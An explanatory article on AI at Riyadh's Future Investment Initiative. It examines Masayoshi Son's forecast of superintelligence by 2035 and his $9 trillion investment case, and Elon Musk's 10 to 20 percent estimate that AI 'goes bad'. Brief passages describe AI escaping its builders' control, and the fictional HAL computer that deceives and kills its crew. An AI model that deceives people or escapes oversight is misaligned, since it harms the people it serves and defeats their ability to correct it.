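# AI at Riyadh's Future Investment Initiative: Superintelligence Forecasts, Risk Estimates and Gulf Ambitions

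## What the Future Investment Initiative is and how AI came to dominate it

The Future Investment Initiative (FII) is an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, launched it in October 2017. Heads of state, bank chiefs and technology executives have come to nearly every edition since. Artificial intelligence (AI) took up most of the sessions at the eighth edition (FII8) in October 2024 and was prominent again at the ninth (FII9) in October 2025. At FII8, Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, forecast superintelligence by 2035, and Elon Musk said by video link that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI going bad.

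The conference exists to serve Vision 2030, the Saudi government's programme to reduce its dependence on oil. The programme needs foreign money, and at FII the kingdom presents its plans in tourism, sport and technology to potential investors. The press calls the conference "Davos in the Desert", after the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. The Forum condemned the name the day before the 2018 conference opened. The resemblance is no coincidence, though, since Richard Attias, for years the public face of FII, was executive producer for the World Economic Forum from 1996 to 2008, according to the FII Institute's *Press Kit 2025* (2025).

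### Who owns it and who pays

FII began inside PIF, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. According to the FII Institute's *2024 Press Kit* (2024), Rakan Tarabzoni led the conference's creation and launch while he was PIF's head of corporate communications, reporting to the fund's governor. A royal order of 29 October 2019 set up the FII Institute, a separate non-profit that now organises the conference, and Tarabzoni became its chief operating officer. The institute's chairman, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, is also governor of PIF and chairman of the state oil company, Saudi Aramco.

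The FII Institute's website says that an "independent" board of trustees governs it. American law requires firms that work for foreign clients to register and answer questions about them, and the public relations firm Fleishman-Hillard did so for the institute in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026). The firm said that a foreign government or other foreign principal owned, financed and partly subsidised the institute, but that none supervised, directed or controlled it. It explained that the trustees are appointed by Saudi royal decree and that the governor of PIF chairs the board. These are the firm's answers, not findings by the Department, and the denial of foreign control is hard to reconcile with a board that the crown appoints.

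The filing does not name the payer. A mailing from the FII Institute (2024) carries PIF's logo as "founding partner", and companies contribute as partners and members. The FII Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Aramco, several international banks and many PIF companies among the partners. The partners include Humain, the AI company that PIF owns, and the SoftBank Vision Fund, an investment arm of Son's group. The institute also counted 1,356 members, two thirds of them corporate and about half from finance. The host of the AI debates and many of the guests therefore have money in AI.

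### From a robot citizen to superintelligence

Three terms recur in those debates. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as a human across most mental work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than any human. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, which in practice requires chips, data centres and electricity.

There is no agreed test for AGI or ASI, and speakers in Riyadh use the terms loosely. Son defines AGI as equal to a human brain and ASI as 10,000 times smarter than one. The institute's annual report describes a scheme to help emerging markets "develop and deploy" what it calls "super AI (ASI)", as if it already existed. Speakers who agree that superintelligence is coming may therefore mean quite different things by it.

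AI was on the programme from the first year, though at that point mostly as spectacle. On 25 October 2017 the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, of CNBC and the *New York Times*, interviewed Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* described a "stilted conversation" in which Sorkin told the robot he had just learned that Saudi Arabia was making it a citizen. The robot replied that it was honoured. CGTN's *In a first, Sophia the humanoid robot gets Saudi citizenship* included a screenshot of the announcement on Twitter by the Saudi government's Center for International Communication, and Fortune (2017) reported that no country had ever given a robot this status before. Business Insider's *A robot who once said she would 'destroy humans'* noted that no details came with the announcement. The episode had no substance as a claim about machines,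 but it brought the new conference coverage around the world. Speakers in Riyadh would again make striking claims about AI on stage without anyone there asking what they meant.

In October 2018, three weeks before the second edition of the conference, Saudi agents killed the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Turkey. The *New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, CNBC, Bloomberg and CNN then withdrew as media partners. World Bank president Jim Yong Kim and US Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin stayed away, as did Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, Larry Fink of BlackRock and Stephen Schwarzman of Blackstone.

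The boycott did not last. At FII9, Dimon, Fink and Schwarzman sat on the same opening panel, Mnuchin was among the speakers, and a Bloomberg TV anchor helped run a session on financial markets. Their return is partly why forecasts made in Riyadh carry weight, since the people in the hall decide where very large sums go.

*Leaders all agree*, a report from FII8 by the Gulf business news site AGBI, found that AI dominated the discussions "like never before" and took up most sessions over the three days. AGBI pointed to the rapid advances since ChatGPT's release two years earlier, and to a local motive, because Saudi Arabia had made AI a central part of its economic plans.

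Attias told CNBC that 52 percent of FII9's speakers came from the technology industry, according to Arab News' *FII9 a 'turning point' as tech and global leaders converge in Riyadh* (2025). He did not say how they were counted, and he was referring to technology in general, "not only AI". Other measures give a smaller share. The FII Institute's draft programme of 19 September 2025 lists two main-stage sessions explicitly about AI on the first day, lasting 40 minutes in total. Most of the rest of that day covered trade, finance, energy and diplomacy. The FII Institute's *FII9 Executive Report*, a selection of highlights, has 44 articles in its three main chapters, and about eight of the titles concern AI or robots. These counts are minimums, because AI also came up in sessions on other subjects, from power supply to retraining. Still, "dominated" fits FII8 better than FII9, where AI was one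 large theme among several.

The same report says FII9 had 10,200 attendees, 650 speakers and 246 panels and discussions, with another 650 people from the media. These are the organisers' own figures, and they are slightly inconsistent. The foreword to the report gives "more than 9,000 delegates", and the annual report calls the 10,200 "registered attendees", which may include people who did not turn up. By either count the event was very large, and no single session represents all of it.

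### Formats, and who asks the questions

Most of what the public hears comes from livestreamed interviews and conversations of 15 to 20 minutes on the plenary stage. A second plenary format is the "Board of Changemakers", a large panel of chief executives. The draft programme for FII9 put eleven of them into a 55-minute session on geoeconomics, an average of at most five minutes each.

Smaller rooms hold the "labs", or breakout sessions. In its guide to a sister event in Miami in February 2024, the FII Institute listed audience questions as a feature of the labs but not of the plenary. Some labs in Riyadh have a sponsor. One at FII9, on whether investors should put impact above profit, was "powered by" New Murabba, a PIF-backed property development in the city. The only speaker on the draft list was New Murabba's chief executive.

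Finally, there are the "conclaves", closed, invitation-only meetings held the day before the main conference. The 2025 draft programme scheduled 70 minutes for each and covered quantum computing, carbon accounting and cryptocurrency. The programme advertises these meetings as "unscripted dialogue", but outsiders do not learn of any candid forecasts about AI that investors or ministers make in them.

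Some of the interviewers are working journalists, and others hold positions at the FII Institute. Attias, then the institute's acting chief executive, was scheduled to interview Evan Spiegel, the head of the social media company Snap, at FII9. The most important of these insiders for AI is Peter Diamandis, a trustee of the institute. He is an American entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for new technology, and Singularity University, which advises business leaders on it. Diamandis interviewed Musk at FII8, and the draft programme for FII9 named him, as "Board Member, FII Institute", to moderate the session on what happens when "digital superintelligence" arrives.

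Diamandis, who asked the questions about the dangers of superintelligence, was both a trustee of the host and an investor in the field, and both roles were public. In the week before FII8, publicists for the FII Institute (2024) offered him to American journalists as a guest, introduced him as a board member, and suggested that he talk about where the institute saw openings for investment in AI and robotics. One of the emails added that he had co-founded a $250 million venture fund for fast-growing technologies.

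The organisers may also pay some of the people on stage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit B* (2025) contains a contract under which the institute hired Attias's own company to produce its Miami summit in February 2025. The budget has lines for "paid expert speakers" and for four moderators. The contract covers only Miami, so it is not evidence that anyone was paid to talk about AI in Riyadh.

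This format is good at getting speakers to commit to specific claims. When a prominent person names a year or a percentage before several thousand investors and on a live video feed, the claim is on the record and anyone can check it later. A friendly interviewer may help, because guests relax and say more than they would to a hostile one. Diamandis also knows the technology well enough to follow up on their answers.

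The format is poorly suited to drawing out the reasons behind a forecast. The FII9 session on superintelligence had 20 minutes for two guests and a moderator, and the printed description did not define the term. That leaves little room to ask what would count as superintelligence, how the speaker arrived at his number, or what evidence would make him change it. If nobody asks, viewers of the recording cannot tell whether he had a good answer. A figure from the Riyadh stage is best read as a sincere-sounding public position, and the argument for it has to come from elsewhere.

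### The tenth edition

The institute had planned FII10, an anniversary edition with the theme "The Power of Legacy", for 26 to 29 October 2026. On 19 October, it told participants that the event would move to 2027. It explained that it wanted to deliver "the full scale, quality, and impact" that partners and speakers expected, and said existing registrations would stay valid, according to Arab News' *FII Institute postpones 10th annual conference to 2027* (2026). Arab News' *Future Investment Initiative sets new dates for 10th edition* (2026) reported that in November the organisers set the new dates for 25 to 28 October 2027.

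Press reports describe attacks that the message did not mention. The Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls much of Yemen, had been striking targets across Saudi Arabia for weeks, including Aramco's headquarters and Riyadh's international airport. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia postpones 'Davos in the Desert' until 2027 amid Houthi attacks* (2026) reported at least 17 dead and more than 300 wounded. The airport closed on 11 October and reopened a week later, but airlines still cancelled 108 flights there, 18 percent of the schedule, on the day of the postponement.

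*Saudi Arabia postpones major investment summit to 2027 amid Houthi attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reported at least 18 dead at the airport. It cited the news site Semafor, which said that big banks and private-equity firms had privately told Al-Rumayyan they feared for their people's safety, while chief executives felt they were expected to come. The organisers had considered letting executives take part remotely. They had done something similar in January 2021, when the pandemic moved part of the fourth edition online.

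The two explanations are broadly compatible. The conference's value depends on who attends, so it cannot reach "full scale" if the bankers will not fly in, and the official wording omits why they might stay away. *FII Institute reschedules 10th Future Investment Initiative to Oct. 2027* (2026), a short item from China's state news agency, Xinhua, attributed the delay to "regional tensions" and also carried the institute's own version.

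FII9 is therefore the latest edition held, and all speakers' remarks about AI at the Riyadh conference date from October 2025 or earlier.

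## Masayoshi Son's forecast of superintelligence by 2035

On 29 October 2024, the first day of FII8, the CNN journalist Richard Quest interviewed Masayoshi Son on stage in Riyadh. Son said that artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he defined as 10,000 times smarter than a human brain, was "coming in 2035", according to The National's *There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad*.

The FII Institute's *FII8 Executive Report* (2024) records Son's estimate that superintelligence would require 400 gigawatts of data-centre power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion in cumulative capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Son thought this was good value and that the stock market undervalued the chipmaker Nvidia.

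### Sorting out the numbers

Son put the capital expenditure at $9 trillion, but some outlets published other figures. Bridge's story for Reuters, *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*, gave $900 trillion, and The Edge Malaysia (2024) reprinted it with a conversion to 3.9 quadrillion ringgit. The National quoted Son as saying $9 trillion, and the organisers recorded the same number. Wallstreetcn's edited translation of the interview, *Super AI will be 10,000 times smarter than the human brain* (2024), also gives $9 trillion in the text but has $900 billion in its headline. The Reuters figure is also impossible on Son's own assumptions, since it is about five times the yearly output he expected from the entire world economy.

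The National made a smaller mistake, writing that ASI would be available "within eight years", or by 2032, and then quoting Son as saying 2035.

Reports differ on what Son meant by "5 percent of GDP". The National presented it as the size of the capital spending. In a longer quotation published by Vulcan Post, a business news site, the 5 percent refers to how useful AI turns out to be. Son took up the view of the "most negative" critics, that only 5 percent of AI's promise would be real in ten years, and replied that 5 percent of world GDP would by then be about $9 trillion a year. In the same answer he put the total cost of building the AI at $9 trillion, so the two figures are easy to confuse. Son made the same comparison at the institute's Miami summit in February 2025, in a clip broadcast in WBUR's *The most powerful tech mogul you've never heard of* (2025). He said AI would replace "at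 least 5% within 10 years", "and that 5% is $9 trillion".

According to the organisers' summary, he predicted that AI would "improve" global GDP by 5 percent or more. That differs from AI doing 5 percent of existing work, which would not necessarily make the economy 5 percent larger.

Son wrongly told the audience that 400 gigawatts was more than the total US electricity supply. American power stations produced a little under 500 gigawatts on average in 2024, so 400 gigawatts would be roughly four fifths of that.

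### What "10,000 times smarter" could mean

Son gave no unit for his number. In the published transcript Quest asks what ASI would do, but not what the 10,000 counts.

Speed is the easiest interpretation to test. A machine 10,000 times faster than an expert would finish a working year's job, some 2,000 hours, in about 12 minutes. But people do not usually mean speed when they call someone smart, and calculators have long been more than 10,000 times faster than people at arithmetic.

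Son's own explanations better fit reading the figure of 10,000 as a number of copies. In his message for SoftBank's 2024 annual report, he called ASI "the culmination of a network of AGI models", and Quartz reported that he told shareholders that June that ASI models would work together like neurons in a brain. On this reading, ASI could be 10,000 human-level systems working together, each with 20,000 of Son's 200 million chips. Once AGI exists, that is a much more modest forecast than a system 10,000 times smarter than a person, just as nobody would call a town of 10,000 people 10,000 times smarter than its average resident.

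Son may also have hardware in mind. According to a Japanese newsletter about a talk he gave in 2023, he attributed intelligence to the number of neurons and to learning (Kita City, 2024). Engineers can multiply the number of chips in a system by 10,000, but the number of chips measures the system's inputs rather than its intelligence.

Test scores cannot express a 10,000-fold difference in intelligence. Most tests have a maximum score, so no machine can score 10,000 times higher than a person who gets half the answers right. IQ ranks people around an average of 100, so twice the IQ does not mean twice the intelligence. Son has still used IQ to make such a comparison, telling a telecoms conference in Barcelona that within 30 years a computer would have 1,000 times the IQ of the average human (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*).

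Economic output can at least be measured in dollars. If a worker produces $100,000 of value a year, a system 10,000 times as productive would produce $1 billion. However, a model could exceed that amount by answering millions of customers without being smarter than any of them, and its earnings would depend as much on competition as on ability.

Son's forecast would be shown wrong if AI in 2035 still fails at ordinary mental work that most people can do. Such AI would not equal a human brain, so it could not be 10,000 times smarter than one in the sense Son intends. If AI can do that work, almost nothing else in the forecast can be checked. Unless Son says what he is counting, no observation could distinguish a system 10,000 times smarter than a person from one 100 times smarter.

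### The case for spending $9 trillion

His investment argument is more precise. Put together from The National and Vulcan Post, it has four premises:

1. Within ten years AI takes over at least 5 percent of the world economy.
2. That 5 percent is worth about $9 trillion a year, which implies a world economy of $180 trillion.
3. About half of the $9 trillion is profit, so AI companies earn roughly $4 trillion a year in net income.
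4. Building the AI costs $9 trillion in total.

Son concluded that the capital expenditure was "very reasonable" and "not too big, maybe too small". In his June 2025 letter to SoftBank shareholders, he again expected a few ASI companies to generate at least 5 percent of global GDP, or about ¥1,300 trillion ($9 trillion at the exchange rate used in the letter), with profit margins approaching 50 percent.

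The arithmetic holds, since an annual income of $4 trillion is 44 percent of a $9 trillion outlay and would repay it in 2.25 years. This ignores the delay between spending and income, but the return is still high when the delay is counted. If companies borrowed and spent $900 billion a year for ten years at 10 percent interest, they would owe about $14 trillion at the end, and $4 trillion a year would be 28 percent of that.

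The result is far more sensitive to the income. If the income were a tenth as large, or $400 billion a year, the return on $9 trillion would fall to 4.4 percent and repayment would take 22.5 years. Companies that had borrowed at 10 percent could not cover the interest.

Son's argument depends on how much of AI's value the companies that build it can keep. Suppose AI does work that used to cost $100, and competition among suppliers pushes the price down to $10. Customers keep the other $90. AI has still taken over 5 percent of the old economy, as the critics allowed, but the industry collects $0.9 trillion instead of $9 trillion. If half of that is profit, the return on the capex is 5 percent, and competition would probably reduce the margin too. In the 2025 letter, Son answers that some companies become more profitable as they grow, as Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have done.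 The precedent is real, but his answer is a claim about market power. Critics can reject it and still grant that AI will take over 5 percent of the economy. Son presented the 5 percent as a generous concession, but his conclusion depends more on the assumption about market power.

Son expected four companies to take most of the profit, about $1 trillion a year each, when Nvidia was earning a little over $50 billion. To be undervalued, Nvidia would also have to be one of the four. Vulcan Post pointed out that its rival AMD was selling AI chips at half the price or less, and that customers such as OpenAI wanted to design their own. According to Ono's *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward* (2026), SoftBank sold its Nvidia stake in 2025 to raise money for other AI investments.

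None of the four premises is about a machine 10,000 times smarter than a person. The spending could pay off without superintelligence if ordinary AI proves useful enough and stays profitable. Superintelligence could also arrive in a market so competitive that its builders lose money.

### How the forecast has moved

Son first put a date on AGI in October 2023, at SoftBank's annual conference in Tokyo. CNN (2023) reported that he expected it within ten years and said it would be ten times more intelligent than all humans combined. *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he expected AI of that level by 2030. He expected artificial superintelligence (ASI) in 20 years, according to TechSpot's *SoftBank CEO says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be here*. By the June 2024 shareholder meeting, Son had changed his schedule. AI News (2024)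 reported that he now expected AI to be "one to 10 times smarter than humans" by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035.

Both versions include a forecast for 2030, but Son had lowered it from ten times the intelligence of eight billion people to between one and ten times that of a single person. Taken literally, the ASI he promised in Riyadh would be millions of times weaker than the AGI he had promised a year earlier. In Miami, four months after Riyadh, he said AI was "becoming a billion x smarter". Multiples that vary this much do not come from any measurement, and it is safest to read them all as meaning "vastly more intelligent".

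Son's date for ASI, by contrast, has only moved closer. The 2035 date he gave in Riyadh was for ASI, although Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in 'Super-AI' isn't that much, says SoftBank CEO* treated it as a quiet delay to his AGI forecast, which had been three years away. In June 2026 he told CNBC that superintelligence was "coming in the next two years" (Quartz, 2026). He added that his public estimate of ten years had been deliberately cautious, and that he had privately expected it in four.

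Four years from the Riyadh session is late 2028, and two years from the CNBC interview is mid-2028. Son's recollection can't be checked, but if it is correct, his private expectation hardly changed, and the 2035 date he gave investors in Riyadh was about seven years later than the one he believed.

He chose the new date because, according to people at OpenAI, one AI model was designing the company's next one. OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models but pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, announced in February 2026, whose developers had used early versions to find faults in its training. Anthropic said that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit share before early 2025, though Claude could not yet design its successor unaided. AI now does a large part of the work of building AI, which it did not do when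 Son spoke in Riyadh. This is evidence for a date earlier than 2035, but it concerns only the pace of progress and does not support any particular multiple.

Son has also raised his estimate of the investment required. In July 2026 he told SoftBank's conference that AI would need $5 trillion a year by 2040, according to GDN Online. He said this would be "a rounding error" if AI revenue made up 20 percent of world GDP by then. Twenty percent of the $180 trillion economy implied in Riyadh is $36 trillion, and $5 trillion is about a seventh of that (somewhat less if the economy keeps growing until 2040). The comparison depends on AI revenue reaching that share, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* noted that Son did not explain the assumptions behind either the $5 trillion or the 20 percent.

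Son's Riyadh figure of $9 trillion, spread evenly over ten years, is $900 billion a year. Stargate, the American data-centre project that Son announced with OpenAI and the software company Oracle in January 2025, aimed to spend $500 billion in four years, or $125 billion a year. The Riyadh figure is about seven times that annual rate, and the 2026 figure is forty times. Capital spending on AI rose sharply in the two years to mid-2026, so seven times looks less outlandish than it did, but forty times is still a very long way off.

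### SoftBank's interest in the answer

Son profits if investors believe his forecast. SoftBank invested $500 million in OpenAI shortly before the Riyadh session, according to Bloomberg's *Softbank's Son Says Nvidia Is Undervalued as Super AI Looms* (2024). By July 2026 it had invested $34.6 billion, and The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* forecast that the total would pass $60 billion by the end of the year, partly funded by a $40 billion short-term loan. SoftBank also controls the chip designer Arm. Son said "Of course" when Quest asked whether SoftBank wanted to be one of the four companies that would take the profits.

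Son also has ties to his hosts. PIF put in $45 billion of the $98.6 billion that SoftBank's first Vision Fund raised. SoftBank and Alat, a manufacturing company owned by PIF, had agreed to invest $150 million in a Saudi centre for building industrial robots, with the first factory due to open that December. "We make robots together," Son said of Alat at FII8, according to Semafor's *SoftBank's Son gives a cryptic update on Saudi robot factory* (2024).

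Son's record with Saudi money is a reason for caution. In 2017 he said he had won over the crown prince by offering him a trillion dollars in return for $100 billion. At the end of June 2024 the Vision Funds were down $2.4 billion overall. But an early investment in the Chinese retailer Alibaba made him one of the most successful technology investors in the world, and SoftBank's profit for the year to March 2026 rose nearly fivefold because of its AI holdings.

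Son's financial interest in OpenAI does not refute his forecast. He may have believed in superintelligence before he invested, since he was predicting machines smarter than people in 2017, years before SoftBank bought into OpenAI. Borrowing $40 billion to buy more also suggests that he means it. But someone in his position would promote AI whether or not superintelligence was coming, so his forecast is little evidence that it will arrive by 2035.

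### "Super dangerous"

Contrary to that interest, Son also said in the interview that ASI without regulation "could be super dangerous". He compared it to cars, which are useful and regulated, but did not say what the rules for ASI should be.

Quest asked about countries or individuals who might want to build harmful AI. Son replied that perhaps 1 percent of people are bad, and that they would not have the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to build it. Asia Business Outlook gives much the same account of the exchange. Son's answer is weak because cost stops only people who must build ASI from scratch and lack the money. It would not stop a rich country or a thief who copied a finished system. It also offers no protection if well-meaning builders lose control of what they have made.

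Son has since sounded more relaxed. In the 2025 letter he wrote that AI without empathy "could pose significant risks", but added that he did not believe AI was "that foolish". That December he told South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, that ASI would treat people roughly as people treat their pets. "They don't need to eat us," he said, explaining that ASI does not eat protein. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now".

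## Elon Musk's odds of AI going badly, and what other speakers answered

Elon Musk spoke at FII8 by video link on 29 October 2024, the same day as Son. He runs the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the AI company xAI. Diamandis, a trustee of the FII Institute, interviewed him for 22 minutes, and New Atlas' *Elon Musk* contains timestamped quotations from the interview.

Musk said AI was "most likely to be great", but there was "some chance, which could be 10 to 20%, that it goes bad". He compared the outlook to a cup that was 80 or maybe 90 percent full. He also called AI "a significant existential threat", probably the most significant one in the near term. About a minute into this answer, he was talking about falling birth rates, which he sees as the longer-term threat.

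### One range, several meanings

Musk did not define "bad". The words "existential threat" suggest human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. But his good and bad percentages add up to 100, so every future has to count as one or the other. A world where AI makes a few people rich and leaves most others without work is neither great nor the end of humanity, and it is unclear how he would classify it.

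He had been more explicit in March 2024, when Diamandis interviewed him at another event, the Abundance Summit. Windows Central quoted him as saying there was "some chance that it will end humanity", which he put at 10 to 20 percent, and noted that he did not explain how he reached that figure. According to a summary of the recording, Moonshots' *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*, he was agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, so his estimate adds little independent evidence to Hinton's. If "goes bad" in Riyadh meant the same as "end humanity" in March, he told a hall full of investors that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance everyone would die, though the milder wording made that easy to miss.

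Some reports give the estimate a deadline of the end of the decade, but Musk set none in the published quotations. The nearest dates, 2028 and 2029, come from his previous answer, about how capable AI would become. The period matters because a 20 percent risk spread evenly over five years is about 4.4 percent a year, compared with about 0.2 percent a year over a century.

Other people have given estimates that, unlike Musk's, include both an outcome and a period. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His number is as much a personal judgement as Musk's.

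Two news outlets led with opposite ends of Musk's range. The National's headline gave a "20 per cent chance AI goes bad", while AGBI opened its report with a 90 percent chance that AI would be good for humanity. Both articles gave the full range further down.

### Ten times better every year

Musk said he felt comfortable claiming that AI was "getting 10 times better per year", so that in four years it would be 10,000 times better, or "maybe 100,000 times". Tenfold improvement each year does give 10,000 after four years, but reaching 100,000 would require almost eighteenfold improvement a year. He admitted that improvement was difficult to quantify, and he did not say what was getting ten times better.

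Son also used the number 10,000 that day, but he was comparing a future AI with a human brain, while Musk was comparing AI in 2028 with AI in 2024. Converting one into the other requires knowing how AI in 2024 compared with a person. If it had a hundredth of a person's ability on some scale, the growth Musk predicted would make it 100 times as able as a person by 2028. If it was already equal to a person, it would reach Son's superintelligence seven years earlier than Son predicted.

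Musk's forecasts are hard to reconcile on a single scale of ability. He thought AI might be able to do "anything that any human can do" in one or two years, and would match all humans combined about three years after that, in 2028 or 2029. At tenfold growth a year, three years would take AI from matching one person to matching a thousand, far short of eight billion. The forecast makes more sense if he meant running millions of copies of a human-level system, in which case the date depends mostly on how many chips are available.

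The forecast period for AI to become able to do anything a human can do ended at the end of October 2026, and AI had not got there. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, which people at OpenAI do routinely.

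At the same time, AI was doing mathematics that no human had managed. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes papers dated 4 December in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. Musk's forecast fails because he said "anything", so one weak ability is enough to make it wrong. But he did say "possibly", and OpenAI's 46 percent was up from 23 percent in March, so he may prove to have been right about the direction but a few years early.

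Musk told Diamandis that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would enter limited production in 2025 and volume production in 2026. Even on his schedule, robots for physical work would only just have been arriving when AI was supposed to be able to do everything a person can.

Musk anticipated complaints about his timing. He said the press reports when he is late but not when he is early, and that Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 11 months instead of the expected year and a half. That is a fair point about factories, which he can speed up by giving orders, but it is weaker support for a forecast about what an entire research field will discover.

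Musk's date for AI surpassing all human intelligence combined has moved only a little. In March 2024 he expected it in 2029 or 2030, a year later than the date he gave in Riyadh. In January 2026 he told Diamandis's podcast that it would happen by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). He had become more careful about individual jobs. According to a Moonshots transcript, he said on the same podcast that AI could already do "half or more" of the jobs that do not involve "shaping atoms", a much smaller claim than "anything that any human can do".

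### Warning of the danger while building it

The day after the interview, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes bad'* that Musk was raising billions for his own AI company, xAI. The company had raised $6 billion earlier that year at a $24 billion valuation and was reportedly in talks for a new round at about $40 billion.

This charge could mean that Musk is inconsistent, because he is building the technology he fears. It could also mean that his warning is good for business, since a technology dangerous enough to end humanity must also be powerful enough to be worth owning. The second reading is the more serious reason to doubt his number, but it applies better to his timeline. Investors have an obvious reason to like a forecast that AI will be able to do any job within two years, but it is less clear that they like a 20 percent chance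 of catastrophe, unless they also believe that xAI would lower it.

Musk said in the Riyadh interview that he had founded xAI to make sure AI serves humanity's interests, according to Saudi Gazette's *Elon Musk predicts a future with billions of humanoid robots* (2024). He complained that other companies train their models to be politically correct at the expense of the truth, and gave the example of a model that rated misgendering a reality TV star as worse than nuclear war.

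In the March interview, Musk advised never forcing an AI to lie, and he illustrated this with *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the film, the ship's computer has orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, and it resolves the conflict by killing them. Musk concluded that an AI trained to be as truthful as possible would be safer.

Honesty would make an AI easier to supervise, because people could ask about its plans and believe the answer. But an AI can know the truth, and even tell it, while pursuing aims that are terrible for people. In Musk's nuclear war example, the model misjudged how to weigh two harms, and more accurate facts about either would not necessarily have corrected that mistake.

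The National contrasted Son's call for rules on AI with another of Musk's remarks, that over-regulation was a "slow strangulation". According to New Atlas' quotations, Musk made the remark in an answer about sending rockets to Mars. He complained that getting a launch permit takes longer than building a giant rocket, and that almost any large project might eventually become illegal. He clearly regards over-regulation as a danger, but the remark does not show that he opposed safety rules for AI, and he had just said that the risk deserved close attention.

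### The same odds two years later

Musk has held roughly the same position since. In July 2025, when xAI launched its model Grok 4, he thought AI would most likely be good for mankind. He also described a future in which the human economy looks quaint, "assuming civilization continues to progress" (Fortune, 2025).

In a July 2026 interview, *The Economist*'s interviewer asked Musk whether the risk of killer robots bringing down civilisation was still 10 to 20 percent. Musk did not deny the danger, according to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类* (2026), a Chinese report whose headline again used only the upper figure. According to a transcript by Cockatoo, he said it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think that he would control an AI vastly smarter than himself. He thought people could try to give it good values and make sure that it cared about humanity. He still considered truth-seeking the most important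 thing for safety, along with curiosity, and in January he had added a sense of beauty. This goes beyond the March 2024 argument because Musk accepts that an AI's values matter as well as its honesty. It still leaves open how anyone would train these qualities into a system or check for them.

In September 2026 the Republican senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI could one day cause humanity to disappear, according to Guénet's *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire l'humanité* (2026). This account is second-hand, but the range and the outcome match what Musk said in March 2024, and again there is no date by which it might happen. At a technology summit in Los Angeles, also in September 2026, Musk answered a question about the growing fear of AI by joking that we are all going to die anyway, as TRT Haber reported in *Elon Musk'tan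 yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026).

AI became far more capable between March 2024 and September 2026, and Musk told Diamandis in a later conversation that "we're in the hard takeoff", according to Moonshots. In a hard takeoff, AI improves so fast that people have little time to react. Most arguments for AI risk treat that as the dangerous case, so one would expect his estimate to have risen. Other news may have reassured him by about the same amount, but it seems more likely that "10 to 20 percent" is his way of saying that the risk is serious and that he remains an optimist.

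### Who gains if it goes well

Several speakers at FII8 were worried about the future that Musk calls good. He told Diamandis that goods and services would become so cheap that anyone could have whatever they wanted, and that people would receive a "universal high income". "If Elon Musk is right", said Jeffrey Sachs, a development economist at Columbia University, wages will plummet for most people, Musk will be worth trillions, and most others "will be worth very little". Sachs added that economic advances were already passing by 74 countries with half the world's population.

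They disagree about ownership. If machines do all the work, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and everyone else needs some way to get a share. The high income Musk foresees for everyone depends on such an arrangement, but he did not say who would pay for it.

Dan Schulman of the investment firm Valor Capital Group gave the most specific forecast about jobs. He expected AI to eliminate 80 percent of customer service workers, half of legal teams, half of bank analysts and all basic software programming, and described unemployment of 15 to 20 percent as "a potential scenario". Governments would then collect less tax while more people needed help. The quotations AGBI published include no date, so the forecast can't yet be proved wrong. However, the occupations he named make up only a few percent of jobs in a country like the United States. Unemployment would reach 15 to 20 percent only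 if AI made similar cuts across most other office work and the people who lost their jobs didn't find new ones.

A year later, at FII9, Diamandis interviewed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who runs the AI company World Labs (transcript in Moonshots, 2025). Schmidt said there might be "a flaw in the argument" for abundance, because technologies like AI have network effects. They become more valuable as more people use them, which favours whoever is already ahead. He expected most of the gains to go to early adopters, well-run countries and perhaps owners of capital, and he worried particularly about Africa.

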